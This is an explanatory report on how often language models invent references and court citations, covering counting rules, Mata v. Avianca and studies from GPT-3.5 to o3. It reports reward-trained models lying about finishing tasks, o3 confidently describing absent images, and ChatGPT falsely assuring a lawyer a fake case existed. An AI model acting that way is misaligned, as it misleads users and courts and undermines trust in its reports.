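# Invented references and court cases from reasoning models without search

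## What counts as a fabricated reference and how studies count them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will write a bibliography or a list of court cases on request, but some of the papers and cases they list do not exist. Developers report that their newer models hallucinate less, meaning they state fewer falsehoods as fact. Have invented references also become rarer?

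In May 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT's new default model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than the previous one on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance, as Axios reported in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). That figure covers claims of all kinds, including doses, dates and legal rules, so it doesn't show whether the model invents fewer references. Not every update reduces errors, either. The version of GPT-6 Luna that OpenAI put into free ChatGPT on October 29, 2026 had higher factual error rates than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though lower rates than the August model, as Infobae reported in *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

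Better evidence comes from studies in which people or programs looked up each reference. These studies differ in what counts as fabricated, what total the fabricated references are divided by and what the model was asked to produce, and each choice changes the result considerably.

### Reasoning models and search

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and so is GPT-5 in its thinking mode. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much such a model reasons before answering. Reasoning models have become harder to distinguish from ordinary chat models. For example, Duke University's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) describes a fast default model that can switch to deeper reasoning by itself when a prompt is complex.

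A model works without search, or closed-book, when it answers from what it learned in training, with no web search, database or supplied documents. In OpenAI's API, web search is a tool that the programmer has to enable (OpenAI, *Web search* guide), so a test that leaves it off is closed-book. Some of the developers' headline figures were instead measured with search available. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* puts incorrect claims at 4.5% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode and 12.7% for o3.

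People who use ChatGPT can be less sure whether it searched. According to the help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, it may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also start a search themselves. Search has usage limits, and in workplace accounts it depends on the person's role. A request for case law from 1993 does not obviously need current information, so ChatGPT may answer from training alone. Links in the answer are a good sign that it searched, but the help page says only that such answers may include them, and it advises readers to open each source to check that it supports the text. The model can also change. According to Infobae, subscribers who use up their GPT-6 messages get the free plan's model instead. A lawyer or student who later says that a reference "came from ChatGPT" has often not established which model wrote it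 or whether it searched.

### The parts of a reference

A journal reference has several parts. For example, W. H. Walters and E. I. Wilder published *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* in *Scientific Reports* in 2023. A reference to it lists those details along with 13(1):14045, which gives the volume, issue and article number. Many references also include an identifier, such as a DOI (digital object identifier), which is a permanent code for the document, or the article's number in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature.

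American case citations pack the same kind of information into a denser form. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, use this example:

Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)

The case name comes first and consists of the two parties' names. The reporter citation, 997 F.2d 762, means that the decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series. The number 767 is the pincite, the page that supports the writer's point. The brackets hold the court (the federal Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit) and the year. Many decisions never appear in a printed reporter and have only a number, such as 2006 WL 644442, from Westlaw or Lexis, the two big subscription databases.

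All the parts of a reference have to point to the same work, and there are several ways for them not to.

The plainest kind of fabricated reference cites a paper or court case that cannot be found to exist. In a Nevada case, a litigant without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which Liu and colleagues report does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal court in 2023 sanctioned lawyers who had also filed non-existent judicial opinions.

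Other references combine real parts that don't belong together. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave the exact title of a published study of cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Liu and colleagues' study includes a similar legal example, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The decision at that volume and page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Someone who looks up only the numbers will find a case and may not check its name.

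A reference can also misdescribe a real work. It may contain a bibliographic error, which is a wrong author, year, journal, page or identifier. When the models in Topaz and colleagues' study got authors wrong, they typically kept the correct first author and invented the rest. In court filings, the error may be in the pincite (the specific page cited) or a quotation. One plaintiff cited *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision, for a quotation that does not appear in it. Misdescribed works and wrong combinations can overlap, since a real title with another work's identifier is arguably both.

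Last, an unsupported citation points to a real, correctly described work that does not support the claim it is cited for. A lawyer in a Pennsylvania federal case cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for what a defamation plaintiff must show about the disputed statements. The decision is real but does not address that subject. Looking up names and numbers cannot catch this kind of error, so somebody has to read the opinion.

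### How the checking works

Topaz and colleagues searched for every title that a model supplied in PubMed, Crossref (the registry in which publishers record DOIs), OpenAlex (an open catalogue of scholarly works) and Google Scholar. Their program ignored case and punctuation and computed a similarity ratio between the supplied title and each title it found. The ratio is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both titles, so identical titles score 1. A person then reviewed every possible match that scored 0.90 or above.

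The manual step matters because an invented paper can pass the threshold if its title closely resembles a real one. Suppose a model changed the last word of the Walters and Wilder title from "ChatGPT" to "Gemini". The true title has 74 characters, the altered one has 73, and 68 of them match. The similarity score would be 2 × 68 / (74 + 73), or about 0.93, which is above the threshold.

A verifiable reference is one that a study could match to a real record under its stated rule. Topaz and colleagues checked the title first and then the identifier, and counted a reference as verifiable if it had a real title and at least one identifier that led to the same paper. They called a real title without a working identifier a "partial match", a title they found nowhere "fabricated", and a refusal to supply a reference "declined". They scored the authors separately, so a verifiable reference could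 still have the wrong ones.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, folded everything into one number instead. Their program looked for candidates in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, another academic search engine, and scored each as

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

where t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap of the authors' surnames, y the agreement of the years and v the similarity of the journal or conference names. A score of 0.85 or more made a reference "existing". From 0.60 up to 0.85 it was "unresolved", and below that, or with no candidate at all, "fabricated". So a real title with the right year and journal but entirely invented authors scores 0.60 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80 and lands among the unresolved.

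Zhao and colleagues checked 100 references by hand, including 35 that the program had left unresolved. Of those 35, 16 were fabricated, four were real, and the human checkers couldn't resolve the other 15 either. Two of the 33 references that the program had labelled fabricated were real. The published fabrication rates are therefore probably too low, as Zhao and colleagues say themselves.

The usual free tool for checking case law is CourtListener, a database run by the non-profit Free Law Project. The project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a service that extracts the volume, reporter and page from a text and looks for them among about 18.1 million citations. It returns any decisions printed at that location, but the user still has to compare the case name. Some citations are ambiguous, such as "1 H. 150", which could refer to either an old Ohio series or the Hawaii Reports.

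If the lookup fails, the service returns "not found", which is a weaker finding than "does not exist". Free Law Project's own example of a failed lookup is 1 U.S. 200, where there is no case. Liu and colleagues got the same code for *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, a real decision that a web search then turned up in another federal court document. This is common. They extracted 27,949 citations from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and CourtListener lacked 2,854 of them, or about 10%. Most were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Commercial checkers can inherit the gap: when the legal technology site LawSites tried one for *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), real cases with only a Westlaw number drew the same message as cases that the reviewer had made up. Some opinions are missing even from the subscription databases, according to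 Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

People also mistype citations. One of the old briefs cited 216 F.3d 659 where the lawyer meant 276 F.3d 659, and nobody would call that a hallucination.

Academic indexes have better coverage than free case law databases, but a reference missing from them may still be real. Topaz and colleagues used OpenAlex to find 548 real works from outside biomedicine that a search of PubMed alone could have missed. They define "fabricated" as unverifiable in four indexes after manual review, and note that a real work could still be misclassified if it is unindexed or its title is heavily reworded.

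Courts have reason to define fabrication narrowly, since a finding of it can bring a lawyer a financial penalty. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, which The Volokh Conspiracy covered in *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein fined a lawyer $2,500. He counted only cases that could not be found by name, or that were not at the citation she gave and had nothing to do with her point. The table compares his rule with those of the three studies. The column for Liu and colleagues shows the rule they used to measure models' error rates; they use a broader, five-part taxonomy to test citation checkers.

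| Fault in the reference | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Judge Gorenstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching work | Fabricated | Fabricated, or unresolved if it resembles a real record | Hallucinated | Fabricated |
| Real title with another paper's identifier, or real reporter citation with another case's name | Partial match | Usually existing, since the score ignores identifiers | Hallucinated | Left out if otherwise correct |
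| Real work with invented authors, or with the wrong page cited | Verifiable, authors marked wrong | Unresolved if no surname is right | Not counted | Not counted |
| Real work that does not support the point | Not tested | Not tested | Not counted | Left out if on the same topic |

A legal study and a medical study can thus label the same mistake differently. None of the three academic counts includes unsupported citations, so a bibliography with a low fabrication rate can still contain many of them.

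### What the rate divides by

A fabrication rate is the number of fabricated references divided by a stated total, and many comparisons go wrong because the totals differ. Suppose researchers send a model 100 prompts, each asking for one reference. The model declines 50 of them and invents a reference for 10 others. The fabrication rate is 10% if the total is all 100 responses, but 20% if the total is the 50 responses that contain a reference.

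Both figures are correct. The first is the share of requests that end in an invented reference, and the second is the chance that a reference the user receives is invented. In a real case close to this one, Topaz and colleagues report 10.2% by the first measure and 21.3% by the second for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined about half of its prompts.

A model abstains when it says that it cannot supply a reliable reference instead of giving one. Readers can work out how much of a reported improvement comes from abstention if the developer publishes all the numbers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives them for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions (not of references). The older o4-mini answered wrongly 75% of the time and abstained 1% of the time, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered wrongly 26% of the time and abstained 52% of the time. Over all questions, errors fell by about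 two thirds. Among the questions that each model answered, they fell from 76% (75/99) to 54% (26/48), a much smaller drop. The newer model also gave slightly fewer right answers overall, 22% against 24%. Whether this is progress depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and it surely is progress for someone filing a brief.

The reported rate also depends on whether a study counts invented references or bibliographies that contain at least one. If each reference has a 10% chance of being invented, independently of the others, the first method gives a rate of 10%, while the second, applied to lists of 20, gives 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Longer lists can also contain more fabrications even when the rate per reference falls. Ten citations at 10% yield one fabrication on average, while thirty at 5% yield 1.5.

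### One missing reference or any twenty

Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it in full. This is harder than listing 20 relevant papers on hypertension, where a model can choose famous ones, because the sentence around the gap may make a narrow claim that only a handful of papers support. A model that has not retained any of those papers can avoid inventing a reference only by refusing or citing a loosely related paper.

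The scoring was more lenient than the request, counting any real paper with a working identifier as verifiable, even if it wasn't the removed reference. This was necessary because in 50 of the 69 passages the removed reference was itself a suspected fabrication from the published literature, so there was no original to recover.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of what the models are asked for, since they gave four models the same 144 questions, without search, under five sets of instructions. With a plain request for five references, their program found real records for 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references. When the instructions also required publication dates within a set window, typically a recent five-year span, that share fell to 11.9%. For GPT-4o, it fell from 23.5% to 1.9%. The references nearly always had dates inside the window, even though the program found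 no real record for most of them.

Asking for a broader survey with eight references raised Claude Sonnet's share to 47.5%, made no clear difference to GPT-4o, and lowered the share for Qwen 2.5-14B, a smaller open model. The extra freedom seems to help a model that has enough real papers to draw on, but a longer list is not easier in itself.

Rates from different tasks cannot form a trend line. Claude Sonnet's rates of 11.9% and 47.5% came from the same model, questions and checking program, but charted under two different years they would look like a fourfold improvement between generations. Publication dates can mislead too, since Zhao and colleagues' 2026 paper covers GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

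Measuring a trend requires using the same prompts and counting rule for successive models. Liu and colleagues did this for law, with eight ChatGPT models and 92 requests for legal documents. Topaz and colleagues came close for medicine, although not every model received every passage. Even with this method, as Topaz and colleagues point out, newer models may do better partly because their training data extends later and includes more of the literature.

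## First counts for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o

*Mata v. Avianca* made invented citations widely known. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to reply that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit, and they needed court decisions to support this.

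Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how the lawyers got the invented cases. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, normally worked in state courts, and his firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, and he thought it was a "super search engine". He first asked it to argue the bankruptcy point, which it did without citing any cases. He then told it to "provide case law", to "show me specific holdings" and to "show me more cases", and it produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that supported him. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases, and it went to the court on March 1, 2023. Castel doesn't name the model, but OpenAI released GPT-4 later that month, so Schwartz almost certainly used GPT-3.5.

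Avianca's lawyers noticed first, and their reply of March 15 listed seven decisions they could not find. The court could not find them either, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. The plaintiff's lawyers filed excerpts of eight, six of which ChatGPT had written.

One of the six was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339. It named three real judges, but its docket number and its page in the *Federal Reporter* belong to other cases. The story changes partway through, from a claim over the death of George Varghese to a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight. The excerpt also cited other decisions that don't exist, and real ones that have nothing to do with bankruptcy stays. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

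In June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of a fake opinion. He based his finding of bad faith largely on what the lawyers did after the first filing, and wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had owned up when Avianca or the court first questioned the cases.

### Academic references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

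The lawsuit proved that ChatGPT could invent court decisions, but not how often it did. Researchers in medicine and geography had already begun to count invented references to academic papers. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) lists six such studies, nearly all of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Of the 732 references they examined, 51% were fabricated. The rates ranged from 17% in a medical study to 94% in a geography study with only 18 references. The models differed so little that most of this spread must come from the topics, prompts and counting methods.

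Walters and Wilder removed those differences by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same prompts in the same week of April 2023. They asked each model for 42 literature reviews like those American first-year students write, on topics such as the purpose of Stonehenge, the effects of Brexit and the health effects of e-cigarettes. For each review, they requested about 2,000 words and at least five scholarly sources.

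They searched Google Scholar, PubMed, WorldCat, publishers' websites and other sources for each reference. If they found nothing, they browsed the journal issue in which the article had supposedly appeared. They counted a reference as real if both the title and the authors matched or nearly matched an existing work, so a wrong journal or page number counted as an error, not a fabrication.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
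|---|---|---|
| All references: fabricated | 55% of 222 | 18% of 414 |
| Journal articles: fabricated | 73% of 128 | 18% of 255 |
| Books: fabricated | 23% of 78 | 8% of 126 |
| Book chapters: fabricated | 70% of 10 | 70% of 23 |
| Websites: fabricated | 50% of 6 | 10% of 10 |
| Real references with a substantive error | 43% of 101 | 24% of 340 |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on almost every measure. The substantive errors were mostly wrong numbers, such as years, volumes and pages. About 26% of GPT-3.5's references were both real and correctly described, compared with about 62% of GPT-4's.

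The share of references that were invented fell from 55% with GPT-3.5 to 18% with GPT-4. GPT-4 cited nearly twice as many works, however, so the number of invented references fell less sharply, from 121 (2.9 per essay) to 74 (1.8 per essay). GPT-4 did no better on book chapters, though the numbers there are small. The invented articles were hard to spot because 98% of them named a real journal. One GPT-3.5 essay included a warning that its bibliography entries were samples and did not represent actual sources.

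References for the student essays were easy to supply because any five relevant works would do. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) set a narrower task in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*. A systematic review collects every study that meets criteria fixed in advance. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard (since renamed Gemini) the criteria from 11 published reviews of randomised trials on the rotator cuff, the group of tendons around the shoulder, and asked the models to name the trials. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong.

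By this rule, GPT-3.5 invented 55 of 139 references (39.6%), GPT-4 34 of 119 (28.6%) and Bard 95 of 104 (about 91%). Bard tended to produce references that resembled each other. In one list, four of the five titles began with the same words about tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, and all four had supposedly appeared in the journal *Arthroscopy*.

GPT-4's rate is well above the 18% that Walters and Wilder had measured a few months earlier. Chelli and colleagues don't compare the two results, but the most likely reason is the narrower task. The human reviewers had found only 3 to 23 suitable trials per review, about ten on average. Chelli and colleagues also tried each prompt with and without a minimum number of papers, and kept whichever version produced more references. GPT-4 also listed many real papers that didn't meet the criteria. Only 49% of the real papers were randomised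 studies, and 22% were systematic reviews, which the prompt had excluded.

The counting rule is a less likely explanation. It still passed a reference with one wrong item out of three, whereas Walters and Wilder required both title and authors to match. Walters and Wilder's rule was more lenient only for some combinations of errors, such as a slightly misquoted title with the wrong year.

However, the narrow task cannot explain everything, because GPT-3.5 invented a smaller share of its references on the shoulder trials (40%) than on the student essays (55%). The gap between the two GPT models was therefore much smaller in this study. Chelli and colleagues report a highly significant difference among the three models, but most of it is due to Bard. A standard test comparing only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.06, so chance could plausibly explain the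 difference between them.

Even the real references were not always useful. GPT-4 found 15 of the 109 papers included in the 11 reviews, GPT-3.5 found 13 and Bard found none. GPT-4 gave the right title for 99% of its real papers, but the right DOI for only 20%. Most of these references would have been partial matches under the rule that Topaz and colleagues later used, which requires a working identifier.

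### Questions about real court cases

The first large test in law, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), instead measured how much American case law the models had retained. The researchers sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts (the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts) and put 14 kinds of question about them to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, in more than 800,000 queries altogether.

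The simplest questions asked whether a named case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is and who wrote the opinion. Harder ones asked for a quotation or whether two decisions agree. Dahl and colleagues had an answer key for nine of the 14 tasks. For the other five, such as stating a case's central holding, they asked the same question twice and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers contradicted each other. A contradiction means at least one answer is wrong, but this method misses mistakes that the model repeats, so the rates for these five tasks are minimums.

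On direct questions with a checkable answer, the models hallucinated between 58% of the time (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2). These figures are far higher than the academic ones, but they are not fabrication rates. They include mistakes about real cases, which are serious but don't put a non-existent case into a brief. For example, GPT-4 named the wrong author for 80% of Supreme Court opinions and did little better than chance on whether a court had affirmed or reversed the decision below.

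Two of the tasks are closer to citing than the others. When Dahl and colleagues gave GPT-4 a case name and asked for the citation, it was wrong for 62% of Supreme Court cases, 73% of appeals cases and 61% of district court cases. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the error rates were 69%, 47% and 27%. When they asked for any case that a given opinion cites, GPT-4 failed at least 83% of the time at every court level, with or without examples. A wrong answer to this second question might still be a real case that the opinion doesn't cite.

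Refusals also complicate the figures, because Dahl and colleagues count them as non-hallucinations. When asked to quote from appeals court opinions, GPT-4 had an error rate of 0.1% without examples in the prompt and 64% with them. GPT-4 probably declined most of the requests that came without examples, since adding examples is unlikely to make a model worse at recalling the opinions.

These questions differ from drafting a brief mainly in that each one names a case, whereas a lawyer who asks for authorities leaves the choice to the model. This makes the brief easier in one respect, because the model can cite famous decisions. Dahl and colleagues found that hallucinations drop sharply for roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases and are most common for district court cases, which a brief can often do without.

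The brief is harder in another respect, because it needs cases that support a particular argument and there may not be any. Dahl and colleagues tested something similar by asking questions with a false premise. When they asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision it had never overruled, GPT-4 accepted the premise 53% of the time and GPT-3.5 82%. When they asked about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, accepting the premise for 69% of Supreme Court cases compared with 34%. Llama 2 almost never accepted a false premise, but often because it denied that the real case or judge existed.

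Schwartz's prompts were much the same. He wrote them as if federal courts had paused the time limit for suing because of an airline's bankruptcy, and asked only for the cases. This part of Dahl and colleagues' study is the closest to *Mata*, and it doesn't show GPT-4 to be consistently safer than GPT-3.5.

The results also fit ChatGPT's assurance to Schwartz that *Varghese* was real. All the cases in the main existence test were real, so "yes" was always the right answer. GPT-3.5 was wrong on only 0.4% of the Supreme Court cases, and GPT-4 on about 20%. Dahl and colleagues attribute the low error rates partly to the models' tendency to say yes about any case, which they confirmed by asking about fake ones. A model with this tendency can score well on such a test and still be useless for checking a suspicious citation.

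So the 58% is good evidence of how well GPT-4 knows case law, but it isn't an estimate of the share of invented cases in a brief. Liu and colleagues later measured that share more directly by asking GPT-4o and other models for whole legal documents.

### GPT-4o and less studied disorders

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o's academic references in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. In June 2025, they had the model write six literature reviews, each of about 2,000 words with at least 20 references. They chose three mental disorders that differ in how much researchers have published about them. Major depression has a large literature, binge eating disorder a moderate one, and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance, a small one. For each disorder, they requested a general overview and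 a specialised review of digital treatments.

GPT-4o supplied 176 references, of which 35 (19.9%) were fabricated. Most of the 35 came from the two less studied disorders.

| Fabricated references | General review | Digital treatments | Both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
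| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

The paper found a statistically significant difference between major depression and the other two disorders. A plausible reason is that papers on popular subjects appear more often in training data. The effect of asking for a specialised review is much less clear. It seems to have made the results much worse for binge eating disorder, which has only about a dozen trials of digital treatments, compared with more than 100 for depression. But body dysmorphic disorder has even fewer such trials, and its specialised review did slightly better than its general one. Linardon and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so each cell in the table depends on a single answer and might have been different on another run.

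Of the 141 references to real works, 64 (45%) contained at least one error, most often in the DOI. (The paper's discussion section gives 77 as the number with errors, but that is the number without errors.) GPT-4o also attached DOIs to 33 of the references it invented, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles, so a working link is poor evidence that a reference is genuine.

Linardon and colleagues do not report whether web search was off. By June 2025 ChatGPT could search on its own. If GPT-4o did so for some of the reviews, its rate of invented references from memory alone could well be higher than 20%.

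### Why people expected newer models to solve it

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 hallucinated less than earlier versions, and Walters and Wilder called it "a major improvement" after checking references themselves. *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, a later comparison of several research tools, also described the change as notable but warned that fabrications persisted. Linardon and colleagues mentioned "expectations of enhanced accuracy" for GPT-4o but found no clear evidence that it had met them.

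Walters and Wilder's comparison is the best support for those expectations. The same people checked both models' answers to the same 42 prompts under the same rule, so the drop in invented references from 55% to 18% reflects a real difference between the models. The drop is also far too large to be chance. GPT-4 gave more references than GPT-3.5, so it did not improve by becoming more cautious, and errors in its real references were rarer too. For broad topics with plenty of literature, it was reasonable to expect the next model to do better still.

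The evidence for a general solution was much weaker. It consisted of one improvement, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, between two models from the same company, and that improvement was small and statistically uncertain on Chelli and colleagues' shoulder trials. Bard, which Google launched after GPT-3.5 was already in ChatGPT, invented nine references in ten, so being newer was not enough. Walters and Wilder thought the problem might last as long as the software treated citations like any other text. GPT-4 also cost $20 a month in August 2023, so people who didn't pay still had GPT-3.5, which invented more than half its references.

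If the rate had fallen by the same proportion again, it would have dropped from 18% to about 6%. GPT-4o's rate was 6% on major depression, though with different prompts. On the two less studied disorders, its rates were 28% and 29%, about the same as GPT-4's on the shoulder trials two years earlier.

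## Reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5 and the first checks of their references

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Over the next year reasoning models became much better than ordinary chat models at mathematics and programming, and many people hoped that they would also stop inventing references. Whether that hope was reasonable depends on what their training rewards.

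### What the training rewards

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) outlines the training method for two later reasoning models. According to OpenAI, the models learn through reinforcement learning to refine the reasoning they write out before answering, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

The method suits problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose the answer to a mathematics competition problem is 204. The model writes many attempts, and a program compares each final answer with 204. Training adjusts the model so that the steps in the successful attempts become more likely. Nobody has to grade the steps. Programming problems work the same way, with automatic tests instead of a known answer. Over many problems, the model develops habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking a calculation or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

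A model can't learn from these habits which court cases exist. *Aves v. Shah* begins on page 762 of its volume because the publisher happened to print it there, and nobody could work out that number by reasoning. Without search, a model can give the page reliably only if it retained the number from its training text. Reasoning can help a little, for instance by exposing a supposed 1993 decision that cites a 2001 statute.

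A developer could reward real references directly, since a program can look those up too. But if the reward depended only on a paper existing, a model could earn it by citing the same few famous papers everywhere. To discourage invention, the reward also has to favour admitting ignorance over guessing. OpenAI's outline doesn't list the training problems, so it's unclear whether they included references.

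Badly designed rewards can also make the problem worse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that reasoning models may learn to be overconfident about uncertain answers, or even to lie about having finished a task, because this earns a high reward in training. To test for this, it removed the images from a set of questions about images. o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The drop is encouraging because describing an absent image is a lot like inventing a reference. However, it is easier for a model to check whether a prompt contains an image than whether it remembers a paper.

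One model can be far better than another at mathematics and far worse at getting facts right. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that o4-mini solved 92.7% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, while GPT-4.1, an ordinary chat model, solved 46.4%. On FActScore, a test of the factual claims in longer answers, 38.7% of o4-mini's claims were wrong, compared with 6.7% of GPT-4.1's. These results don't prove that reinforcement learning caused the errors, because the two models also differ in size and many other ways.

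### Law students with o1-preview

The first randomised trial of a reasoning model in legal work took place in October 2024, weeks after o1-preview came out. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) compared o1-preview with a legal research tool and with no AI. The participants were 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, nearly all in their second or third year.

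Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* describes the six assignments, which resembled the work of a first- or second-year lawyer at a firm. Students wrote an email to a client, a legal memo, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate cases, an analysis of a complaint, and a persuasive letter about a non-compete clause. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, assigned at random. Vincent AI, made by the legal publisher vLex, finds relevant legal sources and bases its answer on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The students had some training with the tools beforehand.

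The graders did not know which tool a student had used. They scored accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, according to Needham (2025) in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*. The gains in the table come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), and the hallucination counts come from Law360.

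| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on the four assignments that improved | – | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Time saved, on five of the six assignments | – | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Hallucinations found, all assignments | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Both tools improved the memo, the complaint analysis and the motion. o1-preview also improved the persuasive letter, and Vincent AI improved the client email. Neither helped with the non-disclosure agreement. o1-preview improved the legal analysis in three of the six assignments. Schwarcz and colleagues saw this as a difference in kind from older models such as GPT-4.

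Neither tool consistently improved accuracy, and Vincent AI lowered it on one assignment. LawNext reports that the one clear gain in accuracy came when students used o1-preview on the complaint, where everything they needed was in a single document supplied by the researchers. One would expect this from a model whose training had improved its reasoning more than its factual knowledge.

The hallucination counts include made-up facts as well as made-up authorities, so o1-preview did not necessarily produce 11 invented cases. It did produce some, since Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* quotes the trial on the model's occasional tendency to hallucinate "entirely fabricated" cases. The four hallucinations in work done without AI are a useful baseline, because students also make things up or get them badly wrong.

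If every student finished every assignment, each condition produced 254 pieces of work. At most 11 of those done with o1-preview, or 4.3%, contained a hallucination, compared with at most 1.6% of those done without AI. These percentages are much lower than the fabrication rates for GPT-4 but aren't directly comparable, because they are shares of assignments rather than references, and some assignments needed few citations or none. The researchers also examined only what the students handed in. o1-preview's own drafts may have contained more hallucinations, since students could have looked up suspicious cases and deleted them.

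The numbers are also small. If the tools made no difference and hallucinations occurred independently, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would turn up about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 3 about 6% of the time. o1-preview probably did introduce hallucinations, since some of the cases were wholly invented, but the trial is too small to measure precisely how many it added. Vincent AI and no AI differed by a single hallucination, yet vLex's press release *Ready for Primetime* (2025) advertised that the company's tool hallucinated less than humans. The abstract of the 2025 draft of *AI-Powered Lawyering* claimed only "roughly the same amount".

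All three counts come from that draft. Schwarcz and colleagues changed some results before publication, including the range of productivity gains, which went from 34–140% to 50–130%, so the counts may not be final either. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the research. OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their products but no money.

The trial had no GPT-4 group, so it doesn't show whether o1-preview invented fewer cases than GPT-4. The researchers compared the two models using earlier experiments with other assignments. In the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, they had called any comparison with an earlier GPT-4 study exploratory for this reason.

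Search does not eliminate hallucinations, despite Vincent AI's low count. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* describes a Stanford study of tools from May 2024, in which Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of queries, Westlaw's AI research tool on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%. The researchers put legal questions to the tools themselves, rather than through students, and also counted answers that misdescribed a real case.

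Students who used o1-preview handed in clearer and often better-argued work, but with more hallucinations. This combination is the most worrying result for a supervising lawyer, who can't skip checking the citations just because the work is well written and carefully analyzed.

### o3 and o4-mini on questions about people

OpenAI's next reasoning models did worse on PersonQA, the company's test of publicly available facts about people. In its April 2025 system card, OpenAI reported each model's accuracy and hallucination rate on PersonQA and on SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions.

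| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA: correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |

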